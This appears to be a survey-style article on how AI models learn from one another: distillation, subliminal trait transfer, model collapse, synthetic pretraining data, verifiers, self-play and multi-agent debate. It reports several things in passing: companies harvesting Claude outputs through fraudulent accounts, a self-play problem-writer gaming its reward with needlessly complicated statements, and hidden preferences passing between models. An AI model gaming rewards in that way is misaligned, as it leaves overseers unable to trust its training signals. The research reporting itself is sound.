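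Tang and colleagues also tested how closely related the two models have to be. They trained teachers to favour an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and measured how much more probable the animal became in the students' answers. In the table below, a run is successful if this increase was larger for its student than for every comparable student trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

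| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but transfer is many times weaker without them. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to require so much training that the students' general language ability declined. Two versions of one model are an intermediate case. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the hidden signal in number lists carried over between OLMo-3's Instruct and Think versions, but more weakly than within one version.

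A close relationship between the teacher and student models mattered less when the teacher graded the student's text using its full set of probabilities. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, these probabilities can reveal the preference quite openly, because a teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" extra probability even in text about something else. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation in some runs, almost none of the transfer from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to the 410-million-weight one remained.

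Abilities can pass in the same hidden way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer ordinary instructions. A second copy of the original model got better at counting letters after being trained on those answers. A third copy, trained on answers from a model without the letter-counting training, stayed at the original accuracy of about 27%.

These results suggest that when student and teacher come from different model families, the student learns mainly what the teacher's text or probabilities openly contain. Hidden transfer, like weight averaging, works best between models with a common starting point. A company that trains on a rival's answers can expect its model to learn the reasoning and coding that the answers demonstrate, but little else.

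### Companies learning from rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lawfare reported that Google and OpenAI made similar accusations that month, and Just Security described a complaint about DeepSeek that OpenAI sent to a US House committee. None of the three companies had responded publicly to Anthropic when TechInformed reported on the accusations.

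Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

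Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times the 800,000 examples that were enough to make older Qwen models good at mathematics, though an exchange is not the same as a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own, and saved exchanges for training. Zhipu had Claude score and clean training data, and Alibaba used it to help develop training software. In those last two cases, Claude was doing the work of an AI researcher, the mechanism Chan and colleagues emphasise, as well as supplying answers to imitate.

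Anthropic also reports from its own research that a model distilled from a leading one can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The exchanges demonstrate general reasoning, which is useful in almost any subject, so subliminal learning isn't needed to explain this. The company says Claude's safeguards against misuse do not pass to the student.

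The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory, where they named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

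The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic sells access to Claude and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it cites distillation as another reason for them. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Counting exchanges shows how much the companies collected, but measuring how much their models gained would require training the same models without those exchanges.

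### Catching up or moving ahead?

Distillation mainly helps weaker models catch up with stronger ones. In Hinton's experiments, the students came close to their teachers but did not overtake them. A student can sometimes surpass its teacher, usually when its training involves more than imitation. Leading companies also distil their own models, mostly to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

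The followers are not far behind the leaders. In February 2026, all three companies that Anthropic accused ranked in the top 15 on a leaderboard from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to TechInformed. The ranking doesn't show how many months behind the leaders they are, or how much wider the gap would be without distillation. The three companies also do their own research and reinforcement learning.

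Collecting a leader's answers takes very little time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. The rest of a follower's delay comes from training and testing its own model.

A shorter delay raises a follower's level once but doesn't permanently raise its rate of growth. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every six months and a follower reaches each level six months later. The follower is then always at half the leader's level, and it also doubles every six months. If distillation cuts the delay to three months, the follower rises to 71% of the leader's level. It grows faster than the leader while it catches up, then goes back to doubling every six months. Rapid progress among *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, is therefore weak evidence that AI systems are speeding one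 another up. If these models learn from a leader's answers, much of their progress could be a repeat of progress the leader made a few months earlier.

A leader can still use distillation to get ahead by combining models it has trained separately. Hinton's student network for speech recognition scored 1.9 percentage points higher than a network of the same size trained directly on the same recordings, but the researchers first had to train ten other networks to get that improvement.

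## Can models trained on AI output surpass the models that produced it?

Distillation, which trains one model on the output of others, can improve the strongest model only if a student can surpass its teachers. If a model's output contains nothing beyond what the model has already learned, AI systems that teach one another will soon have nothing left to teach, however quickly they can exchange information.

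### The argument for a ceiling

Suppose a model's training data end just before the results of a drug trial come out. If the model writes a million pages about the drug and a second model trains on all of them, the second model will have no more information about the outcome than the first. Some pages may contain a correct guess, but nothing distinguishes them from the pages with wrong guesses.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, make this argument precise with a theorem called the *data processing inequality*. Let X stand for the facts a model should learn and Zₜ for the weights of the model in generation t. The *mutual information* I(X; Zₜ) is the number of bits by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the facts. If generation t writes text, and generation t+1 trains on that text and nothing else, then

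I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

Random sampling makes the text more varied but adds no information about the facts, because the random choices don't depend on them. In practice, each generation of models also loses a little information, because it is trained on a finite sample of text and learns it imperfectly.

The limit changes if something outside the model influences the training. With an outside signal S, the inequality becomes

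I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The last term is how much S reveals about the facts beyond what the model already knows. S could be a laboratory measurement, newly written human text, a program that tests answers, or another model with different training data. The term is zero if S only repeats what the model knows. A positive term makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

A signal can also stop being external. Li, Sun and Deng trained a model to judge whether chatbot answers met certain criteria, which it had to infer from each conversation. They then retrained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. It judged the same answers in every round but accepted fewer each time, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its critiques looked plausible in every round, so reading those from a single round would not have revealed the problem.

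### Facts and their consequences

The data processing inequality doesn't account for the work of drawing conclusions. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine, in principle, the best move in every position, so a library of perfect games adds no information to them by Shannon's measure. But a player who can't calculate trillions of positions would learn a great deal from the library.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this difference in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They point to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength without training on human games. To describe what such a system learns, they define *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. It can be roughly estimated by training a model on the data and adding up how far the error is above its final level at each step. A file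 of random passwords scores close to zero because there is nothing to learn, so the error never falls. Unlike Shannon information, epiplexity can increase through computation alone.

Hinton's proposal that a model could train on contradictions among its own beliefs depends on the same difference, since the model would be working out what its beliefs already imply. Computation can improve a model a great deal in chess, mathematics and programming, where fixed rules determine the answers. It helps much less with the drug trial, whose outcome depends on patients the model has no data about.

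### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention.

A bell curve shows how it happens. Start with a bell curve whose variance is 1, draw 100 numbers from it, and fit a new bell curve to those numbers by the standard method, maximum likelihood. The fit measures spread around the sample's own average, which lies a little closer to the sample than the true average does. The expected variance of the new curve is therefore 99% of the old one. If every generation draws 100 numbers from the latest curve and fits another, the expected variance after 100 generations is

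0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37,

or 37% of the original. Most runs do worse than this, because a few with unusually high variance pull up the average. In half of all runs, less than about 13% of the variance remains. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages, because developers train one series of models and not thousands. In its own refitting experiment, the variety of the final model vanishes with probability one.

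When models train on AI output, rare facts disappear first. If a fact appears in one sentence in a million, a sample of a million sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two sources of error in language models besides sampling: a model may be unable to represent the data fully, and its training may not find the best fit.

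Models collapse more slowly when each generation has more data. With a million numbers per generation instead of 100, the bell curve would lose a millionth of its expected variance each generation. *Position* (2025), a paper about the different meanings of "model collapse", estimates that the expected number of generations before a simple model loses all variety is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy, or variety, of the original data. It concludes that, on this simple model, total collapse poses "virtually no present threat". However, rare facts can disappear long before all variety is lost.

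The bell curve example discards the original data after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the original data. They trained small language models on 470 million tokens of children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories of the same size, and trained a new model for the next generation. The models' error rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. Keeping the data also held the error roughly constant for models of molecules. For pictures of faces, the error still rose, though more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

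A simple statistical model explains the difference. If E is the first model's error and every generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n × E. If every generation keeps all the data, it is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6 × E, or about 1.64 × E. The text from generation i makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise has 1/i of the effect, and squaring gives 1/i². The researchers also considered replacing all the old data with ever larger amounts of synthetic data.

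| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with ever more synthetic data | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | E | E |
| 10 | 10 E | about 2.9 E | 1.55 E |
| 100 | 100 E | about 5.2 E | 1.63 E |

Keeping the data limits the damage, but in this calculation the hundredth model is still 63% worse than the first.

Models can also train on one another in networks. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model in such a network collapses if its data come, directly or through other models, from a model without a stable source. A model can train entirely on another model's text without collapsing if that other model draws only on stable sources.

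### Rewriting the web

Good human text for *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, is limited, so developers also have models rewrite web pages. The source stays stable because each rewrite starts from human text.

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models at Meta with up to 3 billion weights each. With enough data, models trained on one third AI-rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text. Models trained only on textbooks that an AI had composed from keywords did notably worse, and mixtures containing these textbooks produced some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. These results come from a single round of training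 on synthetic text, so they don't show what would happen over many generations.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared ways of rewriting web pages by training models with 1.2 billion weights on the results. A model trained only on the web text used in the training mixtures averaged 11.82 over 12 benchmarks, and one trained on the best web dataset they tested averaged 13.77.

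| Format of the rewritten pages | Rewritten pages only | Half rewritten, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Every mixture of rewritten pages and ordinary web text led to higher scores than either did alone, although for mathematics problems the gain over rewritten pages alone is too small to mean much. Rewritten pages helped most with factual knowledge and reading comprehension, while ordinary web text was better for common sense.

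The rewriting model didn't need to be large. A student with 6.2 billion weights scored 16.85 when trained with pages rewritten by a 1-billion-weight model and 16.69 with pages rewritten by a 27-billion-weight model. Most of the knowledge comes from the original pages, and the smaller model puts it in a form that is easier to learn from. In distillation, by contrast, the teacher supplies the knowledge.

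Variety in the training text mattered more than how well it followed instructions. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Qwen 3 followed the instructions for writing mathematics problems perfectly, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. Yet the models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Qwen 3's text was repetitive, with 7,619 of 10,000 outputs in a larger sample beginning with the same word.

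A model can even benefit from rewriting by a model of its own size. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights got better at answering questions about a small collection of documents after training on rephrasings written by models of the same size. This counts against the claim that model output never adds anything useful, and it fits Finzi and colleagues' point about limited computing power. The rephrasing added no new facts, but the models learned more of the facts already in the documents. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), rewriting took 19% of the total computation for a model with 1.1 billion weights.

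### Many sources with different mistakes

A model can outperform everyone it imitates if they make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this in *Transcendence* (2024) by training chess models on games between human players rated up to a set limit. The models were given only the moves, written as text, and had to infer the rules. With a limit of either 1000 or 1300, the models played at around 1500.

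Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time. If it instead always plays the most common move, as if taking a majority vote among the players, it plays the best move every time. The chess models did almost exactly this when the researchers set a very low temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely move.

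The vote fails when players make the same mistakes. If 60% of them fall into a trap, the low-temperature model always does too. A third chess model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to its less diverse data.

None of this exceeds the ceiling, because the games together contain more information than any single player has. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of individual mistakes *skill denoising*. It distinguishes this from *skill selection*, relying on the right expert for each question, and *skill generalization*, combining skills to do something no single expert could.

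AI teachers can be pooled, as Hinton's ten speech recognition networks were, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Voting among them removes random errors but not the shared ones. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) tries to prevent this by training each copy on different data from their joint work, so that they keep reasoning differently. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a related approach in which models grade one another's work instead of their own.

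### Strong students of weak teachers

In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), researchers trained a model with 0.5 billion weights on 30% of a set of human judgements about which of two replies to a question was better. The model then labelled the remaining pairs, and the researchers used its labels, counting the confident ones more heavily, to train models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights.

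After the large models were trained on the tiny teacher's labels, an automatic judge preferred their new answers to their old ones 56.6% of the time, averaged over four subjects. With human labels, the figure was 53.9%. The difference is small, and the judge was itself a model, but the tiny teacher's labels worked at least as well as the human ones.

The large models could already write good answers about baking and engineering, and the labels from a model a fraction of their size showed them which kind people prefer. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise explains the effect as drawing out knowledge the strong model already has. Weak-to-strong training can therefore produce a student far better than its teacher, but most of the student's ability comes from its earlier training.

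### How a verifier raises the ceiling

A *verifier* is a check from outside the model, such as a test suite or proof checker, that tells right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model solves each of many hard problems with a probability of 5% per attempt. If it tries a problem 64 times, the chance of at least one correct solution is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ = 96%.

On average, about three of the 64 attempts are correct. The verifier discards the rest, so the model trains only on correct solutions. After training, it may solve these problems half the time. It may also succeed in 5% of its attempts at problems it used to solve once in a thousand tries, so the next round can train on those.

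The verifier supplies the outside signal S. When 5% of attempts succeed, each verdict carries at most 0.29 bits of information, so 64 verdicts carry at most 18 bits. That is far less than the trillions of bits that copies exchange when they share weights, but it is new to the model. Li, Sun and Deng describe systems, including LegoNE and AlphaEvolve, that have found algorithms in this way, some with better proven guarantees than the best that people had designed.

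Telling good answers from bad ones is often easier than producing good ones, and a verifier doesn't have to do it perfectly. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that imperfect verifiers prevented collapse both in a matrix calculation and in summarising news.

A verifier's consistent mistakes are more dangerous than its random ones, which tend to cancel out. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated retraining in a simple statistical model in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Filtering the data through a verifier improved the model at first, but in the long run the model settled at the verifier's "knowledge center". If the verifier is wrong about something, the model ends up wrong about it too. A proof checker rarely causes this problem, but a model that grades essays easily could.

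The amount of data also matters. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models that trained on the same number of filtered answers in every round improved at first and then got worse, while models that trained on more answers each round mostly kept improving.

### Problems that models set themselves

People can write only a limited number of problems with answers that a verifier can check. In *self-play*, a model generates its own challenges, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

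In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both write and solve programming puzzles. In one kind of puzzle, the model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model must then predict that output without running the program. If it succeeds in a fraction r of its attempts, it earns a reward of 1 − r for having written the puzzle, but nothing if it always or never succeeds, so the reward is highest for puzzles that are hard but solvable. The table shows average scores on separate benchmarks of programming and mathematics.

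| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Most of the Qwen models' gain was in mathematics, though they had practised only on code. The smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps on puzzles like its own, while the two larger Qwen models kept improving. "Zero" in the title means that this stage used no human-written problems. The starting models had already learned programming and mathematics in pretraining, and the computer that ran the programs supplied the correct answers.

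Self-play without an outside check stalls sooner. R-Zero, another method from 2025, trains one copy of a model to write problems and a second to solve them, and scores the problems by how well the solver's answers agree with one another. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero stops improving after a few rounds, and that a method that takes its problems from a knowledge base gets further. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to problems that only look varied. These problems return to earlier types after a few rounds, or use the same reasoning in different words. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites a study that found that models normally collapse when developers don't control which data enter training or don't tie the reward to reality. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has learned what its problems can teach, more training amounts to distilling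 the model into itself.

Even with a perfect verifier, the practice problems a model writes can get worse during training. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in the proof-checking language Lean. For each statement the model hadn't proved, a second copy of it wrote an easier, related one as a stepping stone. In long runs, the second copy learned to earn rewards by writing needlessly complicated statements. Over 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original statements. The first copy proved many of them but learned little that helped it prove the original ones.

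The researchers added a third copy of the model, the Guide, to score each stepping stone for relevance and clarity. This kept the stepping stones simple, and the solver went on to prove more of the original statements. By extrapolating the solver's progress, the researchers estimated that its success rate would level off at 67.1%, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. The estimates are uncertain by about a percentage point, so the Guide's advantage is modest. Self-play as a whole had a clearer advantage, with a limit about 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

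After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the statements than a related model with 671 billion weights. But the large model had only four attempts at each statement, while the small one had 1,600 and was trained after every eight.

### New abilities or better odds?

Reinforcement learning with a verifier raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

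The original model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second.

| | One attempt per problem | 64 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better than the original with one attempt at each problem, but worse with 64. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because one original model reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 very hard problems that it answered correctly. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training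 made existing solutions more likely and often reduced the range of problems a model could solve. Distillation from a stronger teacher did extend that range.

Other researchers disagreed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites two replies from 2025. Wen and colleagues argued that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. Yuan and colleagues argued that models learn new skills by combining old ones, so a model that can calculate f(x) and g(x) can learn to calculate f(g(x)). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on a planned sequence of problems.

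The experiment in Lean partly supports both sides. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the statements, despite 4 million attempts with training throughout, as one would expect from Yue and colleagues' work. With stepping stones, the model proved almost 10% of those statements after 8 million attempts. It also proved more statements overall than the original model did through repeated attempts without training. What a model can learn from its own attempts therefore depends partly on which problems it practises on.

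The distinction between ability and reliability also depends on k. With enough attempts, even a program that types at random will eventually produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million attempts to one in two, the model could technically solve the problem before training, but hardly anyone would have found it useful for that.

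Reliability matters most in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Training could therefore let a model complete much longer tasks by making each step more reliable, without teaching it any new kind of step.

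## Do AI agents improve by reading and questioning each other?

AI systems can also help one another without any training, by exchanging text while they work. Several attempts at a problem usually beat one even if the agents share nothing, so researchers have to compare a team with the same number of agents working alone to find out whether the exchange itself helps.

### Debate and voting

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues proposed a method now known as *multi-agent debate*. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one.

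The final vote can raise accuracy even without the debate. Suppose each agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and the agents make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three of five agents are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68%.

But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose instead that every copy gets the same 30% of the questions wrong, and that each copy gets 86% of the other questions right. Each copy is still right about 60% of the time, but adding voters can't raise the group's accuracy above 70%.

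| Voters | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% |
| 25 | 85% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

With five voters, the two cases look the same. The difference appears only when more copies join.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of debating from that of voting. They gave seven sets of questions to groups of five agents. The table shows average accuracy for debates in which every agent read all the others' answers.

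| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did better than debate. It also used less computing, because each agent answered only once. Much of the gap between the two methods for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six datasets, both methods averaged about 73%.

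*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a debate among three agents over three rounds with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model, so both methods used nine answers. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of the four tests, but it never beat the vote, and on common-sense questions it did 2.3 points worse. It also processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the agents reread one another's answers in every round.

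### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, debate doesn't change an agent's expected accuracy. An agent's belief is like a jar of ten balls, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then looks at the answers of all five agents, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each.

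If all the agents start with the same jar, three of the five answers are right on average. The jar then holds nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. A lucky round with five right answers raises the share to 73%, and a round with only one lowers it to 47%, but the gains and losses cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. If pₜ is the agent's belief in the right answer after round t, then

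E[pₜ₊₁ | everything up to round t] = pₜ.

Debate also makes the agents more alike, because they have all seen the same answers. In this example, a vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 67.5% of the time after one round.

The proof assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it listens to, and that every answer counts equally. The second assumption leaves out the main reason for debate, that a good argument should persuade more than a bad one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this proof alongside one by Hu and colleagues in which debate does help. In that proof, the agents' expected accuracy rises in the next round if one answer in the current round points strongly to the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that stating confidence can also raise expected accuracy if confident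 answers are right more often.

*When Debate Helps* (2026) found that the gain from debate depends on whether any of the first proposals is correct. Agents did correct one another in the equal-budget tests, changing wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. On these short questions, however, using the same amount of computing for more separate attempts worked at least as well as debate.

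### Passing on discoveries during a long task

Longer tasks give agents more to tell one another, such as a trick that works or an approach that has already failed. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let identical agents share a folder with a message log and a list of scores, and compared these teams with equal numbers of agents working alone. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal themselves.

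Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents finished 8.0% of the games. Five agents working separately finished 2.2%, counting a game as finished if any of them finished it, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team. The team used nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents, but the 33 separate agents used almost five times as many tokens as the team. In one game, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

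These averages depend on a handful of games, since teams of five never finished 21 of the 25. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve the benchmark easily, so the experiment is most useful for what it shows about communication.

A second task was to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent in a team of three proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its version was slow and hardly raised the score. A second agent read the message, rebuilt the idea without looking at the code, and made the search fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. The third extended the rule to count contact with the walls. The team's program filled 94.5% of the space, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 agents working alone and 89.4% for the previous record.

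Communication didn't always help. When each of the five agents had only a fifth of the usual number of moves, the team did worse on two games than one agent with the full number. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues think the difference is due to feedback. Agents can tell from a game level or a packing score whether a teammate's discovery is an improvement, but they have no reliable way to rank unfinished solutions to the command-line tasks. A verifier therefore helps agents exchange ideas as well as train on them.

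Other comparisons also give mixed results:

- Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent under the same conditions, all running GPT-4.1. At most one of the systems did better on average, and the other five trailed by 2.6 to 11.3 points.
- Newer models did not make teams an obvious bargain. On a programming benchmark, teams of GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 agents cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as one agent, and Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a statistically significant difference in score in only one of four comparisons.
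- Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, found a large effect from organisation. On 23 hard mathematics problems, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% with independent agents, 57% with a team of four, and 78% with a system that explored alternatives and had a team check each promising answer.

Agents that share everything at once can lose the variety that makes it useful to have several of them. Lattimer and colleagues designed their system to avoid what they call an "idea basin", a single line of reasoning that agents settle into and don't leave. Park and colleagues had a similar worry, so they told each agent to claim a different approach and to adopt a teammate's only after seeing a clearly better result.

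### Notes and code that others can reuse

Messages are useful while a team is working, but later agents need a more durable record. *Shared memory* is a file or database where agents save findings for others to read. A *skill library* holds instructions and code for other agents to use. If one agent works out how to extract tables from a bank's scanned statements, it can save its script so that the next agent doesn't have to solve the problem again.

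Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, tested what happens when agents use one another's experience to rewrite their own software. The agents changed the program around the model, including its tools, instructions and order of work, while the model's weights stayed fixed. In each round, the system chose two agents and collected their past code changes, a failed task from each, and the logs of what had gone wrong. Both agents read all of this and then produced improved versions of themselves.

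The comparison system improved one agent at a time, and that agent had access only to its own history. The system ran for twice as many rounds, so both systems created the same number of agents.

| Benchmark | Separate histories | Shared histories |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 68.3% | 88.3% |

The system with shared histories had started at 20.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but sharing doesn't account for the whole rise. The researchers switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. They made the same switch in the comparison system, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two. Some of the gap could come from the systems' different rules for choosing which agents to improve.

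The tools the agents invented give more direct evidence for sharing. The researchers identified nine that mattered. The best agent with shared histories had eight of them, while the best agent in the comparison system had five. Other agents in the comparison system had invented the missing four, but in separate lines of descent, so the best agent never received them.

The improvements also helped when the researchers replaced the underlying model with others from the GPT and Claude families. Unlike averaged weights, a tool can benefit any model that can use it.

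### Did the agents on Moltbook learn from one another?

These teams had a common task and, usually, a way to measure progress. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, had neither. Agents there write posts, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. Many also work as personal assistants or programmers, so they could have practical experience to share. The site registered over 2.8 million agents in three weeks.

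*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied about 231,000 posts and 1.55 million comments. It found roughly nine statements for every question, and 93% of the comments were independent responses rather than parts of a conversation. Posts averaged 31.7 comments in the first eleven days, but only 1.7 by the third week.

Agents could still have learned by reading without replying. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs of this in agents' later posts. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar posts had similar numbers. If agents learned from votes, their later posts should have moved closer to their popular posts and away from their unpopular ones. The movement was no greater than when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post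 also had no measurable effect on an agent's later writing, compared with a random post from the same day.

*MoltNet* (2026) found more influence in a month of data from 148,000 agents. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and adopted the habits of the communities where they posted. Both studies can be right, because an agent can post more often, or in the local style, without taking up anyone's ideas. *Form Without Function* (2026) attributes much of the behaviour on Moltbook to the agents' instructions. The agents' behaviour changed overnight when the site's fixed rules changed, but they largely ignored softer guidance.

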